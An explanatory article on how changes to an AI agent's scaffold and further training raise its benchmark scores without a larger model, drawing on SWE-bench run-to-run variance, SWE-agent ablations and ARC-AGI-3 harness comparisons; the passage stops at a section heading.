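# Jumps in AI Agents' Abilities from Scaffolding and Reinforcement Learning

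## What counts as a jump in an AI agent's abilities without a larger model?

The term "AI agent" now usually means a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by operating software tools. For years such models improved mainly because developers trained larger ones on more data. Developers can also start from an existing model and either rewrite the software around it or train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from further training and from extra computation when the model is used. Whether a gain counts as a jump depends on what the test measured and what else changed.

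### The parts of an agent

Suppose users report that an open-source program miscounts the days in leap years, and someone asks a language model to fix the bug. The program's code is in a repository, a shared collection of several hundred files with automated tests.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. It gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict text from an immense collection of examples. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The examples include a great deal of code and many bug reports. Even so, a model that has only been pre-trained may follow the leap-year complaint with another complaint, because web pages often continue that way.

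Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples, such as repairs that programmers wrote. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. When an automatic check, such as running the repository's tests, determines the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an older setting, in which the episode ends after a single response, from "agentic" reinforcement learning, in which the model takes many actions in an environment it can only partly observe and may be rewarded only when it completes the task. A post-training run's base model is the model it starts from, whether that model comes straight from pre-training or already follows instructions.

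Even a well-trained model only outputs text, so it cannot open a file by itself. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's context, tools, memory and action loop. For the leap-year fault, a simple scaffold gives the model the complaint, a list of files and a few commands. The model writes a command to search for "leap", and the scaffold runs the search and adds the result to the model's context. The model then requests a file and proposes an edit. The scaffold applies the edit, runs the tests and returns the error messages. This repeats until the model signals that the job is finished or the budget runs out.

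*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) sorts a scaffold's work into six responsibilities: what the model observes, what enters its context, how the loop proceeds, which actions are possible, what the system stores, and how it checks and limits the results. Changing any of them can help the agent without changing the model. For example, if the scaffold never ran the tests, the model would get no signal that its edit had broken another part of the calendar.

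Many researchers call the scaffold a harness. In the textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, the whole arrangement fits in one line: "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". It follows, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, that a test of an agent measures the model and the scaffold together. (Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models.)

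### What a failed test shows

If the agent fails to repair the fault, its expressed agency was too low for the job. Expressed agency is how well the whole system pursues a goal over many steps under a test's stated conditions. Latent competence is ability that the model's weights, the numerical connection strengths that training adjusts, already support but that the model does not show under those conditions. The failure does not show whether the model has the latent competence to make the repair.

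Philosophers of cognitive science draw a similar line between performance and competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and they describe several ways a competent model can fail. The test may require a skill beyond the one it is meant to measure. In experiments they cite, models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence than when they asked the models which was better English. For a repair agent, the extra requirement might be a strict format for submitting edits. The model may also have too little room to compute, and can sometimes solve a problem it had failed once it is allowed a longer chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning before an answer. Or one mechanism inside the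 network may interfere with another. In one small network, memorised answers still spoiled the output after the network had formed a general method for a type of addition.

Scores can also vary by chance. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, from the same starting state. A low score can also come from a broken task, which Anthropic says is the most likely cause when a leading model fails every one of many attempts.

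Latent competence is still not a safe default explanation, because any failure is compatible with it. A claim that the ability was there all along needs its own evidence, such as results from repeated attempts or light further training. Success can also mislead, since an agent that appears to repair the leap-year fault may be reproducing a published fix from its training data.

### Conditions for a step change

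A step change in expressed agency, as opposed to merely a higher score, requires:

- the same tasks before and after;
- the same scoring;
- a gain that is large against the usual variation between runs, and against the usual difference between one generation of models and the next;
- a known change other than the scale of pre-training.

Researchers commonly run each task only once, which makes it easy to underestimate how much results vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real repair tasks much like the leap-year example. A repair passes if it fixes the failing tests without breaking others. They ran every combination ten times at each of two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Across 60,000 attempts, the pass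 rates of the best and worst runs of an identical system differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported gain of two or three points from single runs may therefore be noise. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes chance, did not eliminate the variation.

Results on individual tasks vary even more than overall scores. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early scaffold for code repair, reports six runs with GPT-4 on a related benchmark. All six scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. Passing a single task that it used to fail is therefore weak evidence that an agent has improved.

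Anthropic's figures give a rough measure of the difference between generations. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40% to over 80% in a year, or more than three points a month.

One comparison by Bjarnason and colleagues comes close to meeting all the conditions. In a scaffold called R2E-Gym, Qwen3-32B, an open model that already follows instructions, averaged 23.9%, while DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding work, averaged 34.4%. Both are built on the same pre-trained model, and the gain of 10.5 points is well outside the noise, though it equals only about three months of general progress at the pace above. The comparison falls short because each model ran at its own recommended temperature. With the temperature at zero for both, Qwen3-32B did better, averaging 22.3% to DeepSWE-preview's 19.2%. So the further training raised the score in this scaffold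 only in combination with a temperature that allows some randomness, and the gain can't be credited to training alone.

The same data contain a bigger gap that comes from the scaffold. Mistral's Devstral-2 model solved 63.5% of the tasks in a deliberately minimal scaffold and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, a difference well above the noise. This might reflect a bad match between Devstral-2 and R2E-Gym more than any merit of the minimal scaffold, and the size of a gain always depends partly on how weak the starting point was.

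All-or-nothing scoring can also make smooth progress look abrupt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that applying a pass mark to a steadily rising score makes the improvement look sudden. Some jumps remain even with graded scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that learned addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure.

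The cause of a gain is hard to identify in commercial models. Developers often publish little about how they build them, and a single release may combine a new pre-trained model, new post-training and a new scaffold. Comparing two such releases can show that the product improved, but not which change improved it.

### Why small changes matter on long tasks

Suppose the leap-year repair takes 50 steps, counting searches, readings, edits and test runs. Assume that every step must succeed, that each succeeds with the same probability *p* whatever happened before, and that the agent never recovers from an error. The chance of finishing is then *p*^50. Raising the reliability of each step from 90% to 99% raises that chance from about 0.5% to about 60%.

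Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length of task *H* that an agent completes at a chosen success rate *s*:

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% | about 0% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | about 0% | 14 |
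| 99% | 90% | 60% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 61% | 693 |

Cutting an agent's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times longer. The size of the measured improvement depends on the length of the tasks in the test. An agent whose success rate per step rises from 90% to 99% improves enormously on 50-step tasks but hardly at all on 500-step tasks, which it still nearly always fails.

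*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports that, across 19 models, final-answer scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training computation and then rose sharply, while a simple regression predicted the accuracy of the intermediate steps well. It proposes that errors accumulating across steps explain this pattern, and that no new ability appears at the threshold.

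Real agents violate both simplifying assumptions. First, they can correct errors. If an agent gets 90% of its steps right on the first attempt, and running the tests lets it catch and fix nine in ten of its errors, it ends up getting 99% of its steps right. Its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 0.5% to 60%, even though the model is no better at first attempts.

The steps of a task are also not independent. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived, so that failures could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. Qwen3-32B's accuracy was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further. Past mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason at length before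 answering.

Across whole tasks, by contrast, an agent's failure rate seems to fall as it proceeds. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted agents' results on a set of research-engineering tasks. Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls during a task. For an agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time, a constant failure rate implies 6% success on four-hour tasks and 93% on six-minute tasks. With the decline that Hamilton estimated, the figures are about 20% and 84%. Assuming a constant rate therefore underestimates success on tasks beyond the half-success length and overestimates it on shorter ones. This need not contradict the running-total experiment,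 which used one repetitive task and no outside feedback. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent that has got through the first hour may have been given an easier task.

Current models still do worse as tasks get longer, and the scaffold affects how quickly their performance falls. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for three-dimensional worlds that must behave correctly through a series of stages. On one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored only about a fifth as high at 13 steps as it did on short tasks. The same model running inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding scaffold, declined the least of the systems compared.

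The exact curve is uncertain, but when a test consists of tasks slightly too long for an agent, a small change in the model's reliability, or in its recovery from errors, can change the agent's score a lot.

### What stays fixed

Improving an agent without a larger model still takes computation. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps of the running total a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at four steps. R1, the version that reasons before answering, managed more than 100. This improvement came from further training, but R1 also does far more computation per answer.

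Reinforcement learning uses computation because the model has to generate many attempts, and a long agent run uses more each time somebody uses the system. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes how the mathematics score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on the problem at hand. It also cites estimates that ten times the computation at the time of use often helps as much as three to ten times the computation in pre-training. Part of the progress that seems to come without scale therefore comes from using more computation outside pre-training, while the pre-trained model stays fixed.

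Allowing more attempts can also make an agent appear more capable. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of its tasks on an average single attempt. With the same weights and scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues report a pass@5 (the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds) of 52.9%. A fair comparison between two scaffolds, or between a model before and after reinforcement learning, therefore sets the same limits on attempts and steps for both sides, or at least states how many each used.

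## How does a scaffold make the same model act more capably?

A language model retains nothing between calls, so beyond what it learned in training, it has only the text that the scaffold sends with each call. A scaffold can therefore make a model fail a task it could otherwise do, by omitting a fact, misparsing a reply or losing a result. Fixing such a fault raises expressed agency without changing the model. Some scaffolds also contribute a skill of their own, for example through a search program, and a higher score is then weaker evidence of the model's own ability.

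### One turn of the loop

On every turn of the leap-year repair, the scaffold builds a context, calls the model, looks for an action in the reply, runs it, returns the result and decides how much of the history to keep. *SWE-agent* reports measurements for several of these stages. Its developers at Princeton changed one part of the scaffold at a time and kept the model, GPT-4 Turbo, fixed. They tested on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 self-contained bug fixes, and the complete scaffold solved 18.0% of them.

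A scaffold builds the context by choosing what the model sees. The model has to guess if it sees too little, and it can miss important lines if it sees too much. SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 lines at a time. The score fell to 14.3% when the viewer showed 30 lines, and to 12.7% when it showed the whole file.

The settings a scaffold uses when it calls the model can end a run for reasons unrelated to the task. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that come without instructions. Some versions of the scaffold prompted the model to summarise the game so far in at most 8,192 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In three runs, the model's private reasoning used up the whole limit, so the summary came back empty. The run ended after four empty replies in a row. Lencevicius raised the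 limit to 65,536 tokens.

Next the scaffold has to find an action in the reply. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, accepts either free text containing the name of an available action or a structured reply with exactly one action. A click also needs whole-number coordinates from 0 to 63. A reply can contain the right idea in a form the software can't use. SWE-agent responds to a malformed reply with an error message and a request to try again. Once a valid reply arrives, it deletes all but the first of these error messages so they don't fill the context.

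GPT-4 Turbo's score dropped most, from 18.0% to 10.3%, without SWE-agent's command for replacing a chosen range of lines. In a plain Linux shell, an agent edits code by rewriting a whole file or using a terse substitution command, and the shell gives no warning when an edit breaks something. SWE-agent also runs a linter, a program that checks code for errors, and discards any edit that fails the check. Without the linter, the score was 15.0%. Even with both aids, 51.7% of runs on the full benchmark had at least one failed edit. An agent starting to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but only a 57.2% chance after a single failed edit, so catching an error early saves more than one step.

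The format of a tool's results also affects how well the model performs. SWE-agent's search command lists at most 50 matches and suggests a narrower query if there are more. The developers also tried a search that showed matches one by one, as many editors for human programmers do. With that search, GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through every match until it ran out of budget or context, and it scored 12.0%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search tool.

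Finally, the scaffold stores or discards history. SWE-agent collapses every observation older than the last five into a single line. Keeping the full history lowered the score to 15.0%, so here forgetting helped. (Given the spread between repeat runs, the three-point effects are less secure than the drop of almost eight points for the editor.)

Forgetting can also make an agent fail, and an experiment by Lencevicius shows when. An agent learns a fact early in an episode and needs it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, OpenAI's small model gpt-6-luna chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the scaffold kept only the most recent turns, the model was still right in all 200 if it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 if it could not. A small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 5.5, was right in all 200 with lookup and in none without it. The failures are unsurprising,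 because the design guaranteed that the fact would disappear. But the difference that lookup made suggests why SWE-agent could discard so much. An agent can reopen a file when it needs the contents again, whereas it has no way to look up an earlier conclusion that it never wrote down.

Lencevicius also tried adding a sentence to the instructions that invited the model to repeat anything it wanted to carry forward. When the fact would otherwise have been lost, this raised gpt-6-luna's success rate from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model always chose correctly when the fact was in its notes, but it had written the fact down in only 21.5% of episodes.

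### SWE-agent and the plain shell

*SWE-agent* is still a good historical case because it compares three ways of using one GPT-4 model on the same repairs.

| Setup with GPT-4 Turbo | Solved, SWE-bench Lite (300 tasks) | Solved, full SWE-bench (2,294 tasks) | Average cost per solved task (Lite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 2.67% | 1.31% | $0.13 |
| Plain shell | 11.00% | not reported | $1.46 |
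| SWE-agent interface | 18.00% | 12.47% | $1.67 |

In the retrieval setup, a search program picks the files that best match the wording of the complaint, and the model writes its repair in one attempt, without running anything. The shell lets the model look through the files, run the code and try again. This raised the score by about eight points, at eleven times the cost. The purpose-built interface added another seven points but cost only 14% more per solved task, so extra computation explains little of the second gain.

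The shell agent's score comes from runs with a worked demonstration in the prompt. Without the demonstration, the agent solved 7.33% of tasks. *SWE-agent* uses this lower score as the baseline when it reports an advantage of "10.7 percentage points" over the shell.

Even with the interface, the model failed to solve most of the tasks. The developers had another model, GPT-4o, sort the failures into categories. About half were repairs that were wrong or too narrow, and 23.4% were series of failed edits. A better editor might have helped with the failed edits, but the inadequate repairs called for a model that was better at programming.

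The choice of scaffold seems to matter less for newer models that are better at programming. Guo and colleagues collected later results in which GPT-4o still ranges from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in a scaffold called Agentless, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 score between 73.2% and 77.6% across three scaffolds. The figures come from different developers, and the narrower range mixes two models. One of the three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, has about 200 lines of code and gives the model only a shell, yet Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with it. A model that handles a shell well seems not to need much of the help that GPT-4 Turbo needed from a special interface. The best scores on SWE-bench Verified are also now above 80%, which leaves little room for the benchmark to show a large gain from a scaffold.

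### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 has provided the most dramatic recent case. Its games use a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or reset, though not every game allows every action. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the 25 public games, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without being told them and apply what it learns across six to ten levels.

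The score compares the agent's number of actions with a human baseline. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and the agent takes *a*, the level earns

*S* = min((*h*/*a*)², 1.15)

The game's score is a weighted average of these, with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2 and so on, and it cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An agent that matches the baseline on the first two of six levels and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or 14%. One that finishes all six with twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. An agent therefore loses many points if it loses track of what it is doing late in a game or explores the same thing twice.

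ARC Prize keeps the 25 public games separate from a "semi-private" set, which it uses for its official leaderboard. It describes the public games as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. But in the same scaffold, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so a score on one set can't substitute for a score on the other.

That scaffold, the Standard harness, is deliberately minimal. It sends the model a record of its past observations and visible replies, including any notes it wrote in those replies, but drops the private reasoning behind each move. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness removes the oldest messages.

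### Two settings that nearly tripled a score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported what happened when the company changed this treatment of history. Its researchers had noticed that Sol thought for a long time before every move but made little progress. Sol could see its past actions but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again after each move.

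The new scaffold differed in two ways. It kept the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, and when the conversation grew too long, it replaced old material with a summary, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

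This result is unusual because agents often improve by using more computation, but Sol improved while generating far less text. It no longer had to work out the same things again on each move. OpenAI published only the combined effect of the two settings, so its result doesn't show which one mattered more.

It does cast doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private set, and attributed their failures to the models themselves. For example, they saw what a button did without forming a general rule, or passed a level without learning the game. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect central to the puzzle, then went back to considering whether it was playing Tetris or Pong. An agent that reasons badly would behave this way, but so might one that loses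 its reasoning after every move, and replays from a single scaffold aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations. Some of the failures do seem to come from the model, such as when Opus 4.7 confidently pursued wrong theories within a level.

### GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds

In September 2026 ARC Prize itself tested OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these semi-private scores, with the cost of each run.

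| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

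With the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than its best Standard score. In the Standard harness, scores varied widely with effort but did not rise steadily with it. "None" scored twice as high as "low", and ARC Prize does not explain why. This may be partly chance, since ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs. The order of the adapter scores may also be partly chance, since they all lie within about three points of each other.

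The adapter also cost less at every setting. On the combinations of game and effort that Astra solved in both scaffolds, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster. Truncation can also raise costs because providers charge less for text they have just processed, and dropping the oldest turns changes the start of the text, which loses the discount. In the lost-fact experiment by Lencevicius, truncated runs with gpt-6-luna cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much as runs with the full history, although they used fewer tokens.

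The model and the scaffold both contribute large gains, and the size of each gain depends on which version of the other is used. In the Standard harness, Sol's best reported score was 7.8% and Astra's was 62.7%, so changing the model added 54.9 points. Moving Astra to the adapter raised its best score by another 37.2 points, out of a possible 37.3. At low effort, where Astra had more room to improve, the adapter added 80.5 points. As usual with commercial releases, the model's share can't be divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning.

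Many reports nevertheless compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which credits the model with the scaffold's contribution too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did this. The mistake is easy to repeat because in late November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* listed 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column, although the GPT-6 figure matches the adapter result and the GPT-5.6 figure is the Standard one. By then OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 100.00%, and Google's and Anthropic's newest models were above 97%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the leading models.

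### Which setting did the work?

Lencevicius tried to separate the causes of the gap between the two scaffolds by testing Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. One version kept the Standard harness's visible text and its invitation to take notes, but summarised old turns. Another version removed the invitation. The adapter also lacks the invitation, but it returns the model's private reasoning.

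| Game | Standard | Summaries and notes | Summaries only | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap without returning any private reasoning. That fits Astra's 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none. If that setting really produces little private reasoning, there was little to retain, so most of the gain must have come from other parts of the adapter.

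The finer division is much less certain because each cell is a single run. Two runs of FT09 in the same Standard setup scored 58.2 and 18.1. The "summaries only" score for FT09 comes from a replacement run, after the earlier one reached 71.4 and then failed on empty summaries. Counting the earlier run would raise that column's mean to 49.7 and cut the share credited to retained reasoning from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games in which the adapter already had a large advantage, so the numbers don't describe a typical game. The results are fair evidence that cutting off old turns caused much of the loss in performance, but the separate value of private reasoning remains unclear.

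The benchmark's published runs of the same model on all 25 public games show the harm growing as a game goes on. With the Standard harness, the agent cleared 39 of the 47 levels it reached at levels 1 and 2, but only 15 of 26 from level 4 onwards. With the adapter, it cleared 47 of 50 and 63 of 75, respectively. The agent finished nine games with the adapter and none with the Standard harness. As Lencevicius points out, a run can contain only one level that the agent reached and failed, so these rates mostly restate where the runs stopped. Still, if a scaffold loses earlier information, its runs would be expected to stop there, once the game has become too long for the context.

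### Neutral conditions or familiar ones

ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the Standard harness. Every model gets the same interface, which makes scores comparable between companies. The interface provides all the information needed to solve a game, and the model can write down anything. The foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill as efficiently as a human, should succeed under these conditions. On this view, the test partly measures how well a model decides what to remember. The lost-fact experiment partly supports this, since gpt-6-luna failed mainly because it wrote poor notes.

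OpenAI replies that its models are trained with their private reasoning in view and with summaries of long conversations, and that they work the same way in its products. A test that removes both puts the models in a situation they weren't trained for and that customers using the recommended settings won't encounter. Testing every model through the same interface can therefore put one company's models at a disadvantage if they depend more on what the interface removes. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number, but any developer can make the same change through OpenAI's public programming interface, and the foundation's own tests of Astra found an even larger effect.

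François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out scaffolds custom-made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to all users and not developed for the test. He conceded that different settings for different providers might create "a potential parity issue", but thought this tolerable if the settings and costs are reported. The article's headline comparison has this problem, since it sets Sol's 38.3% on the public games, with OpenAI's settings, against a semi-private score of 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with the official scaffold.

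The Standard score is better for ranking models under one fixed interface, but it is badly misleading as a prediction of how Astra will perform in a product that keeps its reasoning. The adapter's score is a much closer prediction. ARC Prize now plans to publish both.

### Keeping information and adding competence

The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games. It gives the model back what it has seen and written, in full or as a summary. Other scaffolds for ARC-AGI-3 contribute more than that, so their scores can't be interpreted the same way.

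PRO-LONG, the scaffold by Fox and colleagues, gives a fairly clean measure of how much keeping information helps. Their baseline was a coding agent that could already read and write files, run Python and save its own notes. They added a log where the scaffold records every action and resulting board, and the agent can search this log with code. With the tools unchanged, the log raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5, an average of 18.0. Further additions, such as special tools for taking notes, helped little.

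GPT-5.5 reached 41.2% this way, with at most 500 actions per game. The same model scored 0.43% on the semi-private set in the Standard harness. The sets differ, and PRO-LONG's agent can run code, so memory alone doesn't explain the gap. But the log accounts for at most 21 points, so GPT-5.5 already scored at least 20% in the plain coding agent. Its near-zero score in the Standard harness was therefore a poor guide to what it could do with ordinary tools.

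Some scaffolds prescribe a method. WorldModeler's prompt, about 600 lines long, instructs the agent to write a Python simulator of the game and keep correcting it. Schema supplies a tool that checks such a simulator against past moves and then looks for a plan by breadth-first search, trying every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on until one reaches the goal. If the simulator is right, the search can find a plan that the model would not have thought of. The model still has to discover the game's rules, but a program that human engineers chose to include does the planning.

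These methods added surprisingly little beyond the log. GPT-5.5 scored 45.1% with WorldModeler, about four points more than with PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. The WorldModeler score comes from a single playthrough of each game. Arcgentica divides the work among an orchestrator and several subagents. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the orchestrator never interacts with the game directly and receives only short summaries, which keeps its context small, so part of Arcgentica's benefit may again be better memory. Fox and colleagues report that Arcgentica scored 39.0% with Opus 4.6, compared with 42.4% for PRO-LONG.

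A scaffold's ready-made procedures can still improve performance. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) studies a scaffold specific to ARC-AGI-3 that can outperform a general agent even when both have the same description of the environment. The general agent could devise equivalent procedures, but it has to decide for itself whether and how to do so. The two systems also differ in several other ways, so the difference in performance can't be attributed to any one component.

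Testing a scaffold on an unfamiliar task gives some idea of how much of an agent's competence is built into the scaffold. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1% in a known game and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The high score had depended mostly on a strategy written for one game. A scaffold that only preserves history should lose much less on an unfamiliar task, since it contains no task-specific strategy.

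The distinction is less clear when the model writes the program. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model built its own software for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a path-finder, then added rules for combat, a model of the moving patrols, and a script to check its predictions against the board. The scaffold let Astra run code but contained no maze solver. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of model and tools because its human testers had no code interpreter, and that is the right description for a comparison with those testers. As evidence about the agent, though, the result differs from one achieved with a search program that engineers installed beforehand, because Astra itself decided to search and wrote the program to do it.

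## How much does the choice of scaffold matter across models and tasks?

People cite SWE-agent's interface and retained history on ARC-AGI-3 because the scaffold made a striking difference in those cases. Studies that test many combinations of model and scaffold are less selective, but their results seem to conflict. In some, changing the scaffold raises or lowers the same model's score by more than 30 points, while in others it makes about as much difference as running the same system twice. Much of the conflict comes from which models and scaffolds the studies compare.

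### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt at a general answer. They surveyed techniques that improve a model after pre-training, including prompts, tools and scaffolds. Ten points on a mathematics test may not be worth the same as ten points on a knowledge test, so they converted every improvement into a common unit. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement from a technique. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute *C′* to reach the same score, then

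compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

Davidson and colleagues' main estimate for agents concerns LATS, a scaffold that makes a model explore several courses of action as branches of a tree, test them and reflect on its failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4, which had only a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5, so LATS improved performance by as much as a more than tenfold increase in training compute would. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation per problem.

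Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains of more than 5-fold, and some more than 20-fold. But the researchers lacked the capacity to run their own experiments, so they took scores from other papers. Those papers seldom included a larger model that exactly matched the enhanced one, so many of the estimates are only lower bounds. The researchers had little confidence in any single figure. The gain also depends on the task. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20-fold on factual questions but nothing on translation. For many agent tasks the measure has no meaningful value, because a model without enhancements can't do the task at all.

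These estimates are now mainly of historical interest. They suggest that in 2023 cheap techniques could already improve performance about as much as large increases in training compute, but the LATS figure compares an agent with a model that had no agent scaffold. Today the usual question is how much better one working scaffold is than another.

### Large differences

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs models on the same tasks in more than one scaffold, typically one designed for the benchmark and a general-purpose one in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) highlights HAL's results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, also a gap of 34 points, and the gap for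 o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, was nearly 48 points.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's data on 18 models, across benchmarks that include programming, web browsing and scientific work. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold made it about 100 times cheaper to reach the same accuracy. They estimate that this equals roughly two years of progress in the efficiency of running models. In a regression that predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the price of the run, adding the scaffold's identity improved the fit more than adding the model's identity.

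The paper gives several caveats about these results. Most of the scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, and nearly all the results are relative to HAL's general scaffold. Many of the same scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Holding price constant may also remove part of the models' contribution, since stronger models usually cost more.

Zhang and colleagues go further in a May 2026 position paper, arguing that for long tasks and leading models of similar strength, the choice of scaffold often affects the score more than the choice of model. They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three scaffolds of their own. The minimal scaffold did not compress history, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The improved one added compression and retries, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. Each score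 is the mean of two runs.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Switching scaffolds changed each model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold changed the score by only 2.5 to 5. On average, the variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance across models. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that this ratio holds generally.

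### The rerun as a yardstick

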